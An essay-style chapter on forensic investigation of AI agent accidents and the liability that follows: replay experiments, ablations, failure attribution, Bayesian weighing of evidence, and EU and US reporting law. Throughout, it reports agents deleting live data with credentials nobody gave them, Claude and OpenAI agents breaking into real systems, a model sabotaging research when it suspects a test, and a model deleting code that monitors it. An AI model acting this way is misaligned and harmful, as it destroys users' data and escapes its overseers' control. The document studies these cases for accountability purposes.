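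Blind ranking should work better than instructing reviewers to disregard the outcome, because they aren't told what it was. But reviewers will guess that something went wrong, so the investigator should mix in files from companies that had no accident. It may be hard to find an engineer who hasn't heard of a famous case such as PocketOS, and some will recognize it even with the names changed. Blind reviewers also can't supply facts missing from the file.

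If blinding is impossible, asking for reasons reduces hindsight bias somewhat. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case with three possible diagnoses. Those who had to write a reason why each diagnosis might be correct showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that asking people for ten ways events could have turned out differently increased the bias, but asking for two did not. People who struggle to think of ten alternatives apparently conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable. An investigator should therefore ask for two or three other ways the agent's task could plausibly have ended.

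### Surprise as evidence

Hindsight usually makes an outcome look more predictable, so an expert who still calls it surprising deserves some attention. How much depends on who the expert is and when they say it. Mark and Mellor (1991) found that workers who had lost their jobs in a layoff considered it less foreseeable than their colleagues who had stayed did. People with a painful stake in an event, such as an engineer whose product has just destroyed a customer's data, may sincerely believe that nobody could have seen it coming.

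Surprise can also show that a person didn't know something without excusing their ignorance. The disbelief of Railway's chief executive at the PocketOS deletion is good evidence that he lacked actual knowledge, but not that he lacked constructive knowledge, because the answer was in his own company's documentation. Surprise among agent researchers with no connection to the company would be much stronger evidence that reasonable inquiry would have found nothing.

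The best records date from before the incident, when nobody could adjust them to fit the result. A forecast, an engineers' ranked list of risks from a safety review, or a message giving the odds of a failure can show what informed people expected. If the software firm's engineers had put "agent uses a key it finds" at the top of their list in May, their surprise in September would be very weak evidence that the incident was unforeseeable. The firm would have one of its better defences if several independent experts had considered that possibility in May and dismissed it for good reasons.

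## Re-running the incident to measure how likely it was

The software firm calls its agent's search for a key a rare fluke. An investigator can often find out whether that is true by running the agent again, but not from the engineers' surprise alone. In a replay, the same agent starts from a reconstruction of the situation before the incident, and many replays show how often the behaviour recurs. An ablation is a replay with one thing changed, such as a guardrail switched on, to see what difference it makes.

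Anthropic revised its explanation of several incidents partly on evidence from re-running them. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later added a fourth, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The July explanation relied on the models' written reasoning. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the September explanation relies on resampling the transcripts (having the model continue them afresh) and on examining the model's internal activity. Anthropic regretted its strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

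### Why one replay proves nothing

A language model usually draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same agent in the same situation may delete a database on one run and finish its job without incident on the next. If it misbehaves in 3% of runs, a single replay will be clean 97% of the time. The software firm could show a court a recording of that clean run, but it would be almost worthless as evidence. At the usual 95% confidence, one clean replay rules out only misbehavior rates above 97.5%, and one recurrence rules out only rates below 2.5%.

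Hosted models can give different outputs on repeated runs even with the temperature set to zero. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that servers process requests in batches of changing size, which alters the rounding, and that some recent models don't accept a temperature setting. Shah got exact repetition from a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed, the number that determines its random draws. But repeating one draw doesn't show how often other draws would have gone wrong. To estimate that rate, an investigator should keep the model version and temperature from the day of the incident and let the seed vary.

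### Rebuilding the situation

1. Copy the files, tools and accounts as they stood before the incident, onto a network with no route to any real system.
2. Install the same model version, harness, instructions, memory and settings.
3. Feed the recorded actions into the copy without the model, and check that the tools reply as they did on the day.
4. Write down where each replay will start, what will count as a recurrence and how many replays there will be.
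5. Let the agent run that many times, and report the rate with its interval.
6. Change one factor and repeat.

The isolation matters because an agent that found its way into one live system may find its way into another.

Step 3 is easy to skip. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded actions from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original experiment's declared settings, only 42 runs matched the record in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every action, 68 did. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in messages about when a login would expire. On database changes and test results alone, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

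More worrying for a case about a stray key, they found that two reconstructions of the same run matched on every check, yet a later request with the same login token succeeded in one and failed in the other. This happened because the system kept its list of cancelled tokens somewhere the checks didn't cover. If the ticket company's key had worked in the replays but not on the day, or the reverse, the replays would be measuring the likelihood of a different incident.

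Replays can also agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment and compared restored copies of each with the run that had continued uninterrupted. Copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail, and restoring it removed every difference. The final pass-or-fail score never differed, so an investigator who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed script instead of a model, so it doesn't show whether such differences change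 what an agent does.

An investigator re-running an incident to measure how likely it was can let tools fail at different moments than they did originally, as long as they fail about as often and in the same ways.

### Counting recurrences

The investigator should define a recurrence by the kind of harm in dispute. If the investigator counts only runs in which the agent reads the same script and sends the same command, the rate will be misleadingly low. A broader definition, such as "the agent uses a credential nobody gave it to delete live data", is better because somebody could have taken a precaution against that. The investigator should record near misses separately, such as runs in which the agent finds the key but asks before using it.

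Suppose the investigator runs the ticket company's agent on its clean-up 200 times, with the login set to fail and the old script in place, and it deletes live data in 6 of those runs, a rate of 3%. The original accident doesn't count as a seventh, because nobody would have run the replays if it hadn't happened. With so few recurrences, the true rate is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval is about 1.1% to 6.4%.

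The earlier detection formula for clean test records then gives the chance that a tester would have seen the behaviour in comparable tests, meaning tests that start from the same situation.

| Result of the replays | Rate it supports | Chance that 100 comparable tests would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 recurrences in 200 | 3%, the best estimate | 95% |
| 6 recurrences in 200 | 1.1%, the low end | 67% |
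| 6 recurrences in 200 | 6.4%, the high end | over 99% |
| None in 3,000 | At most about 0.1% | At most about 10% |

With six recurrences, the software firm would have trouble arguing that testing could not have revealed the fault, since 100 tests would probably have revealed it even at the low end of the range. With none in 3,000, the firm would have good evidence that a modest set of tests would have missed the fault. But the investigator should then check the reconstruction again, because the behaviour did happen once. Either the ticket company was very unlucky or the reconstruction lacks whatever triggered the behaviour.

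Few figures like these exist for the accidents people argue about most. For example, AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a website last reviewed in June 2026, lists no published investigation in its case file on the Replit deletion. The website advises investigators to treat findings from replays as "rates, not facts".

### How often the situation arises

The 3% applies only to sessions in which the login fails while a working key to live data lies within the agent's reach. Suppose the login fails in 1 session out of 500, and 1 customer in 10 has left such a key where the agent can read it. The situation then arises in 1 session out of 5,000, and the overall rate is

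0.03 × 1/5,000 = 0.000006, or 6 in a million.

At that rate, 10,000 tests on randomly chosen jobs would have had about a 6% chance of producing a deletion, compared with 95% for 100 tests that set up the situation on purpose. Whether the software firm should have found the fault therefore depends on whether a tester should have thought of the situation, and for the reasons given earlier, a tester probably should have. The firm's position would be much stronger if the agent misbehaved only when a login failed during a clock change while two other agents were editing the same file.

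The number of sessions also matters. If customers start 100,000 sessions a day, a rate of 6 in a million means about four deletions a week, and the firm should have heard about them soon after release, whatever its tests had shown.

The ticket company can't rely on the same figure. Its key was already in the folder, so its agent faced the situation whenever the login failed, and the rate was 6 in 100,000 sessions. Over 1,000 sessions a year, that is about a 6% chance of losing the live data. Even if the agent deletes data in only 1.1% of such situations, the chance is about 2% a year, well above the 0.4% at which the backup in the earlier example was worth its price. A company that didn't know whether it had such a key would have to use the average for all customers, which is 0.6% a year, with an interval from about 0.2% to 1.3%. Because that interval includes 0.4%, the replays wouldn't show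 whether the backup was worth its price, at least if this were the only way to lose data.

All of these figures depend on an estimate of how often the situation arises, which usually has to come from the developer's logs. If that estimate is ten times too low, the overall rate will be too, and the interval around the 3% does not account for this error.

### Changing one thing at a time

An ablation can test the claim that a particular guardrail would have prevented the harm. Suppose the investigator adds an instruction telling the agent not to use credentials it wasn't given, runs another 200 replays and counts 2 deletions instead of 6. This fall of two-thirds is weak evidence that the instruction helps, because if it had no effect, chance alone would split eight deletions at least that unevenly more than a quarter of the time. With 1,000 replays of each version, a fall from 30 to 10 would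 be strong evidence.

The results of 1,000 replays for each change, again invented, might look like this:

| The one change | Delete commands sent to the live system | Live data lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Instruction not to use credentials it finds | 10 | 10 |
| Forced stop after a failed login | 0 | 0 |
| A week's delay before deletion becomes final | 31 | 0 |
| Another developer's model in the same harness | 4 | 4 |

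Adding the instruction would have helped, but a third of the losses still occur with it. With the delay, the agent sends about as many delete commands as before, but nothing is lost. Investigators need to count attempts and losses separately, because the delay would look useless if they counted only commands. The last row weakens any claim that every agent would have done the same, though the other model may well have faults of its own. OpenAI compared harnesses in a similar way after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

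Each change also needs a trial on ordinary jobs to measure how much it reduces the agent's usefulness. A forced stop that interrupts 1 session in 500 is a minor nuisance, but one that interrupts 1 in 10 might make the agent not worth buying.

Ablations are poor at dividing blame. Either removing the stray key or adding the forced stop would have prevented all 30 losses, so the ticket company's mistake and the software firm's omission each look wholly responsible. Shah addresses this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. If harm occurs only when two faults are both present, whichever is added second accounts for all of it. Each fault comes second in half the orders, so each gets half the blame. In a simulated example with a known answer, the method gave the two responsible steps 0.44 and 0.45.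 A court needn't accept such a split, because the formula doesn't account for what each party knew or what its precaution would have cost.

Ablations can also help distinguish a confused agent from one that knows it is breaking a rule. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes code meant to monitor it. Blocking destructive commands until a user approves them would be enough if the model was only trying to speed up the program, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around the block. In the ticket case, the investigator could label the key "opens the live system" and run the replays again. If the deletions stop, the agent had probably misunderstood what the key did. If they continue, clearer labels would not have helped, which strengthens the case for an enforced limit.

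Sometimes replaying an incident without deliberately changing anything is informative enough. In one of the fictional scenarios that Lynch and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors a payout notice that the company's lawyer had not approved. In another run, it recognised that the payout figure was too low and refused to send the notice. An inability to see the problem therefore can't explain the first run.

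### Finding the decisive step

A replay can start at any point in the run. Suppose the ticket company's agent deletes live data in 3% of replays that start at the beginning of the task, 40% of those that start after it has read the script, and 95% of those that start after it has written a plan to use the key. The agent had already made its decision when it issued the delete command. The last two figures show roughly where the accident became likely, and so where a check would have helped most.

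To locate that decision, Shah has an investigator re-run the incident many times from each step, making the agent decide again, and measure how often the harm still follows. Shah picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference, since an early step may seem important only because everything after it is also re-run. The rule worked on simulated examples with a known answer, which differ considerably from a real agent using real tools.

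Asking an AI model to read the log and name the decisive step would take far fewer resources than re-running the incident. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best accuracy on the step was only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing.

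Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what the agents wrote but not what they had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that in at least 21% of the cases nobody could reliably name the step that caused the failure from such logs. They collected 220 failures with complete records, and a model named the correct step in 30.3% of them, compared with 17% when they withheld the inputs and the description of the system. Accuracy rose to 33.3% when the model could also re-run parts of the system. Even the human experts who supplied the right answers often disagreed about the step at first.

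Newer models do better, but not well enough for a court to rely on. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested current models on the collection that Zhang and colleagues had built. The best result was 52% on short logs (9 steps on average) and 39% on longer ones (29 steps on average). The 39% is 11 correct answers out of 28, so it is very approximate. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports average accuracies of 40% to 44% with six models on seven collections, counting an answer as right if it fell up to three steps early. On a collection of difficult programming tasks, accuracy ranged from 13% to 23%.

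Some of these scores may also overstate the models' ability. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a rule which always names the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the collections they studied. In most of the failures they recorded, the agent had given up, and replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 cases (11%). In those 66 cases, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

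When a model identifies a step as the cause of a failure, it is safer to treat that as a hypothesis and test it. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that edits the suspected step and reruns the agent to see whether the result changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar method, which turned a substantial fraction of failed runs into successes.

But an agent may also succeed on a second try without any help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore compared each correction with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues. When the researchers chose the step at random, 27.7% of placebo runs succeeded. Without the comparison, a useless correction would have seemed to cause these successes. The best of 13 models proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though its lead over the other models could have been chance.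 No model proposed a correction that worked for five of the 62 failures.

If a prompt from the hosting company would have made the agent stop and ask, the company could have prevented the loss. That doesn't mean the company caused it, because a change can prevent a loss without correcting the original mistake.

### Asking testers who do not know what happened

Whether a tester should have thought of the situation is still a matter of opinion, and anyone judging after the accident knows what happened. A blind rediscovery test reduces the effect of hindsight. The investigator gives several teams the agent as it was the day before the accident, with its design documents and the research published by then, but doesn't tell them about the accident. Each team looks for the most serious faults it can find within a realistic budget, perhaps two engineers for two weeks and 5,000 runs.

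If four out of five teams discover that the agent uses keys nobody gave it, the software firm can hardly claim that a reasonable inquiry would have missed the risk. If no team does, that helps the firm's case but doesn't prove it, because there is still a 1 in 20 chance that all five would miss a fault that 45% of such teams would find. The investigator should also record when each team found the fault, because the parties will disagree about how much testing was reasonable. A discovery on the second day counts against almost any firm, while one that took nine days and 4,800 runs may count only against a large developer.

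Keeping the teams from knowing about the accident is as hard as in a blind ranking of risks, and mixing in agents that had no accident helps here too. If the teams use an AI model to write their tests, it should be one trained before the accident and without web access, because otherwise it may draw on reports of what happened. The investigator should decide in advance how closely a finding must match the accident to count as predicting it. Otherwise, every team that finds a problem involving passwords will seem to have predicted the loss.

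The closest published attempt seems to concern a chatbot's habit, mentioned earlier, of passing off calculations as web searches, rather than an accident. The habit began with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues simulated that model's release and ran an automated audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would have surfaced the habit before release. OpenAI also found that conversations from the public WildChat collection brought out the habit about as often as real use did, so outsiders could have looked for it too. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what they hoped to find, and a habit that appears in ordinary conversations is easier to discover than one that requires a failed login and a stray key.

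### When the replay is not like the incident

A low rate in replays may mean that the behaviour is rare or that the reconstruction is poor. Williams and colleagues' forecast of the calculator habit in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and when they compared their simulation with the real service, they found that poor reconstruction was the main reason. With a perfectly faithful simulation, their largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. An investigator can look for such problems by checking whether the replays reproduce the known rate of something harmless, such as how often the agent asks its user a question.

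Websites are hard to reproduce because they change. Saved copies cover only the pages the original agent visited, and a replayed agent may go elsewhere. The investigator can have another model imitate the missing pages, but should report those runs separately, since nobody can check an imitation against a page that no longer exists.

The model may also behave differently if something looks wrong and it suspects a test. Replays are less likely than invented scenarios to raise that suspicion, because they start from a real record. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 took 5.1% of simulated conversations for tests, about the same share as for real ones. A careless copy would lose this advantage, for instance if every customer in the database were called "Test User".

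A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave better. In Irregular's test, a model apparently attacked a real website because it took the site for part of the exercise. In the scenario where Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project, Lynch and colleagues found that the model wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. An investigator should report the rate with and without the runs in which the model voiced suspicion, and treat a large gap as a reason to improve the copy.

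Incidents that involve several agents are even harder to re-run. The investigator can replay one agent and hold the other agents' messages fixed, but those messages will stop making sense as soon as the replayed agent does something new. Running all the agents afresh avoids that problem, but each replay then unfolds differently, and it may take thousands to see the same harm again. If another company owns one of the agents, the investigator may only be able to measure how a single agent responds to the messages it received.

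Outside investigators may also be unable to run the exact model. The fourth incident in Anthropic's report involved an early, unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6, which was not available to outsiders. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR also asks for models to be retrained without part of their training data to see what caused the behaviour (it calls these tests ablations), which normally only the developer can do.

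If the original model is no longer available, a closely related model can still provide some evidence. The investigator should first check whether the substitute behaves like the original in other recorded jobs. If it does and also searches for keys, the fault was probably not unique to one version. If the substitute never searches for keys, that result shouldn't count in the software firm's favor, because the model's developer may have trained the behavior out after the accident.

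### Who chooses the conditions

Either side can get a convenient rate without falsifying anything. The software firm might start each replay with a slightly clearer instruction, while the ticket company might start after the agent has already read the script. Either company can also run several batches of replays and report only the one that suits it. Suppose the true rate is 3% and a company runs ten batches of 200 replays. On average, the batch with the fewest recurrences will show a rate of about 1.3%, and the batch with the most will show about 5%.

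The best protection is for the parties to agree on the conditions before anyone runs a replay, including the starting point, the definition of a recurrence and the number of runs. If they can't agree, each can propose a version, and an independent examiner can run both. The difference between the two rates shows how much the result depends on the disputed condition. Whoever runs the replays should hand over every run, including trial runs, because stopping as soon as the numbers look good can skew the result almost as much as hiding the bad batches.

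Plans sometimes have to change, for example when a tool turns out to be missing from the copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp froze their plan before a second round of experiments, then added two comparisons after seeing some of the results, and said so in the paper. Disclosure lets an opponent argue with a change they couldn't otherwise discover.

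## Weighing the findings when evidence is disputed or missing

The findings in the ticket case could easily conflict. Replays might show the agent deleting live data in 3% of comparable runs, so 100 tests under those conditions would probably have revealed the fault. Yet five blind teams might all miss it because none of them thought to test with a key left in an old script. Both results could be sound, and the investigator would still have to decide which explanation is more likely.

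### Evidence for each explanation

A finding favours an explanation only if it would turn up more often when that explanation is true.

| Finding | Which explanation it favours | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had a report of the same behaviour and did nothing | Negligent design | A dated decision that weighed the risk and gave a sound reason for accepting it |
| The agent could destroy live data in a few steps, with no enforced limit in the way | Negligent design | Proof that the access came from a flaw nobody had discovered |
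| A few dozen replays reproduce the harm | Negligent design | Proof that the copy lacked a safeguard the original had |
| Blind teams with a realistic budget miss the fault | Unforeseeable emergence | An internal message that predicted it |
| Several tested limits failed together in a new way | Unforeseeable emergence | A shared weakness that a design review would have found, such as one password for all of them |
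| Thousands of replays never reproduce the harm | Unforeseeable emergence | A missing trigger that brings the harm back once somebody restores it |
| The agent broke a clear instruction | Fits both | Earlier tests in which it broke similar instructions |
| The engineers were astonished | Fits both | A list of risks they wrote before the accident |
| The company repaired the fault within days | Fits both | Records showing that it had rejected the same repair earlier |
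| The developer had published no safety tests | Fits both | The tests themselves |

The agent's misbehaviour is weak evidence by itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly argues that a harmful action does not show that the model meant harm, and that researchers who looked into alarming behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations. But an innocent motive doesn't clear the developer, as with OpenAI's "honest mistake" over deleted files.

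Investigators should look for the evidence in the last column before they reach a conclusion. According to noze, Anthropic's revised account of its models' break-ins includes recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. Noze also reports that Anthropic acknowledges it had already documented such failures in other Claude models. A documented tendency is much harder to call unforeseeable than one model's mistaken belief about one test. However, the documents would have to predate the incident, and one of the four break-ins dates from January 2026.

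### A worked example with likelihood ratios

An investigator can make the weighing explicit by giving each finding a likelihood ratio. This is the chance of making the finding if the company was negligent, divided by the chance of making it if the company took reasonable care. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone investigating the software firm starts at even odds and makes three findings:

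- The firm had received a specific warning. The investigator would expect one in 60% of negligent cases and 15% of careful ones, a ratio of 4 to 1.
- The agent had a short route to the live data. The investigator would expect that in 75% of negligent cases and 25% of careful ones, or 3 to 1.
- Blind teams failed to find the fault. They would fail in perhaps 40% of negligent cases and 80% of careful ones, or 1 to 2, which helps the firm.

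The investigator multiplies the starting odds by each ratio:

1 × 4 × 3 × ½ = 6.

The odds are 6 to 1 for negligence, or about 86%. The remaining 14% includes the chance of an attack or a risk that the firm reasonably accepted, as well as unforeseeable emergence. This result applies only to the software firm. The hosting company needs a separate calculation, because a warning that reached only the software firm is not evidence that the hosting company was negligent.

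Multiplying the ratios works only if each one takes into account the findings already counted. Suppose the investigator also has a news article that repeats the warning. Counting it as another 4 to 1 would raise the odds to 24 to 1, or 96%, even though the article adds no new information.

Partial overlap is harder to notice. If the warning was about stray keys that open live systems, many of the firms that received it probably had a short route to live data, including some careful ones. Among cases with that warning, the investigator might expect such a route in 90% of the negligent ones and 60% of the careful ones. Finding the route then multiplies the odds of negligence by 1.5 instead of 3, and the final odds fall to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

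All of these ratios are judgements, because nobody has a large set of agent accidents with agreed answers about who was negligent. A cautious investigator might choose 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 3, and end at a 57% probability of negligence. A bolder one might choose 8 to 1, 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, and end at 96%. Writing the ratios down still helps, because it shows where two experts disagree. If they differ only over the warning, they can try to find out how many careful firms received similar ones. The starting odds matter less here than one might expect, because with the original ratios negligence stays more likely than not as long as the investigator started above 1 to 6, or about 14%.

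Courts are wary of this calculation. In *R v Adams* (1996), England's Court of Appeal objected to asking a criminal jury to use Bayes' theorem, the rule behind it, to combine evidence. An investigator should use the calculation to work through the evidence, but give the court reasons instead of a percentage.

### Who loses when doubt remains

A civil claimant normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. If the judge thought negligence 86% likely, the ticket company would have proved negligence, but at exactly 50% it would not. It would also have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss.

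Judges don't have to choose between the explanations the parties offer. In the *Popi M* case (1985), the owners of a ship that sank in calm water off Algeria told their insurers that a submarine must have hit it. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine extremely improbable but accepted it because the other explanation seemed even less likely. The House of Lords reversed the decision, holding that the owners had failed to prove their case. Similarly, the ticket company does not win just by showing that the software firm's explanation is far-fetched.

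An accident can itself be evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He could not say what anyone had done wrong, but the judges reasoned that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses without negligence, and left it to the owner to show otherwise. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". American courts traditionally ask whether such accidents ordinarily happen without negligence and whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm.

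Exclusive control is a problem for the ticket company because three companies controlled different parts of the system. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a California patient had a similar problem. He woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and had no way of knowing who had caused it. The court required all the doctors and nurses involved to explain their actions. Courts have seldom applied that idea far outside medicine.

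The other requirement is easy to misjudge because it depends on how common carelessness is. Suppose a careless company has a 1% chance each year of losing live data to an agent, and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. If 100 companies out of 1,000 are careless, they will have about 1 accident a year and the other 900 will have about 1.8, so most accidents will happen to careful companies. If 300 are careless, they will have about 3 accidents and the other 700 will have about 1.4, so a judge could fairly infer negligence from the accident alone. With these rates, the inference is sound only if more than one company in six is careless.

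Lost records can also count against the party that lost them. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. American federal courts have applied a narrower rule to electronic records since 2015. A judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the lost data before telling jurors to presume it was unfavourable. If the party was only careless, the judge can order only what is needed to make up for the loss.

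That rule covers only data that a party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. A party normally faces no penalty if a 30-day schedule deleted a log before anyone complained, so the ticket company has another reason to send its preservation letter in the first hour. Such a schedule deletes helpful and damaging logs alike, so the missing log has a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 1. If somebody deleted the log by hand the day after the letter arrived, the ratio might be 5 to 1 or more.

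### Europe's presumptions

Under the EU's product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and the manufacturer can request evidence from the claimant.

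The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

The safety rule can cover a product that lacks legally required logging. Few claimants will benefit soon, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's logging rules.

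If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely. The claimant can establish the difficulty without explaining how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. A family whose agent erased the family's photographs could therefore ask for the developer's logs, and if the court ordered the developer to disclose them and it did not, the court would presume a defect. The ticket company could not rely on these rules because it is a business.

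Claimants also depend on national law. If a country is late in adopting the directive, as Austria appears to be, claimants there generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

Developers can object that presumptions punish them for being honestly uncertain. A developer may hand over every log and still be unable to explain why its model searched for a key, because nobody can yet reliably read such reasons from billions of weights. It might be unable to rebut the presumption even though it has the right to. A small firm that built its agent on another company's model may not hold the decisive evidence at all.

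Claimants can reply that the developer, not the injured person, decides what to record and how long to keep it. Suppose that in 100 hypothetical accidents, complete logs would reveal a defect in 60 and clear the developer in 40. If claimants lost whenever logs were missing, a developer would pay least by keeping none. If developers lost instead, a developer without logs would pay for all 100 accidents, including the 40 where logs would have cleared it, so it would have a strong reason to keep logs.

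The reply is convincing for facts that somebody could have recorded, such as whether the hosting company's warning reached the model, but not for questions that no record could answer. On those questions, the developer is liable however carefully it kept its logs. This amounts to strict liability, and lawmakers who want that should defend it openly. The directive partly reflects the difference. A plausible claim is enough when a manufacturer withholds evidence, but a claimant who relies on technical complexity must show that a defect or causal link is likely.

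### What companies have to report

Reports to regulators could fill some of the gaps, but they cover few accidents, and most need not contain much.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The article has no list, and a first report may be incomplete |
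| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model |
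| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Much the same |

Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule would be useful everywhere.

None of these laws would require anyone to report the ticket company's deletion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a disaster with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased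 catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in qualified. They also object that determining whether a model deceived its developer requires the information that a report is supposed to provide.

In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found that no agent breakout had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November. They also doubt that the Hugging Face break-in was a "serious incident" under EU law, since it caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed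 no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, which was discovered later.

The most useful report is the one called for in the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, are asked to describe the chain of events and analyse the root causes. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

Data protection law would matter more to a ticket company in Europe. The accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach, and the company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator what happened, roughly how many people it affects, what the consequences may be and how it has responded. The company would write this report itself, so it would gain a dated record of the incident but no new evidence.

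### Who can demand the evidence

A lawsuit usually produces much more evidence than a regulator's form. In American courts, the parties must hand over relevant documents on request, and they can subpoena companies that nobody has sued. If the ticket company sues only the software firm, it can still subpoena the hosting company's logs. The request should name specific items, such as the commands received with a certain key on a certain day, because a demand for everything about safety is easier to resist.

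The EU's AI Office can demand information about the most powerful models, evaluate them itself and request access to source code. It has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and companies can face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales. Fischer and Presta write that the office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had only sent requests for information. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. Their reach is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both happened during testing.

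In the United States, senators have mostly sent letters. midian182 reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* that Josh Hawley gave OpenAI's chief executive until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and that Richard Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September. METR president Chris Painter stressed at a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

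The METR and Redwood Research inquiry into the break-in depended on OpenAI's consent. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps in the data. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

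The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could request data and interviewed nine researchers in some depth, but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they marked in the text, such as some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

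An inquiry on these terms can establish a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI took reasonable care, which depends largely on its safeguards. It would be a mistake to cite the report as clearing OpenAI of negligence, because the agreement ruled out that question.

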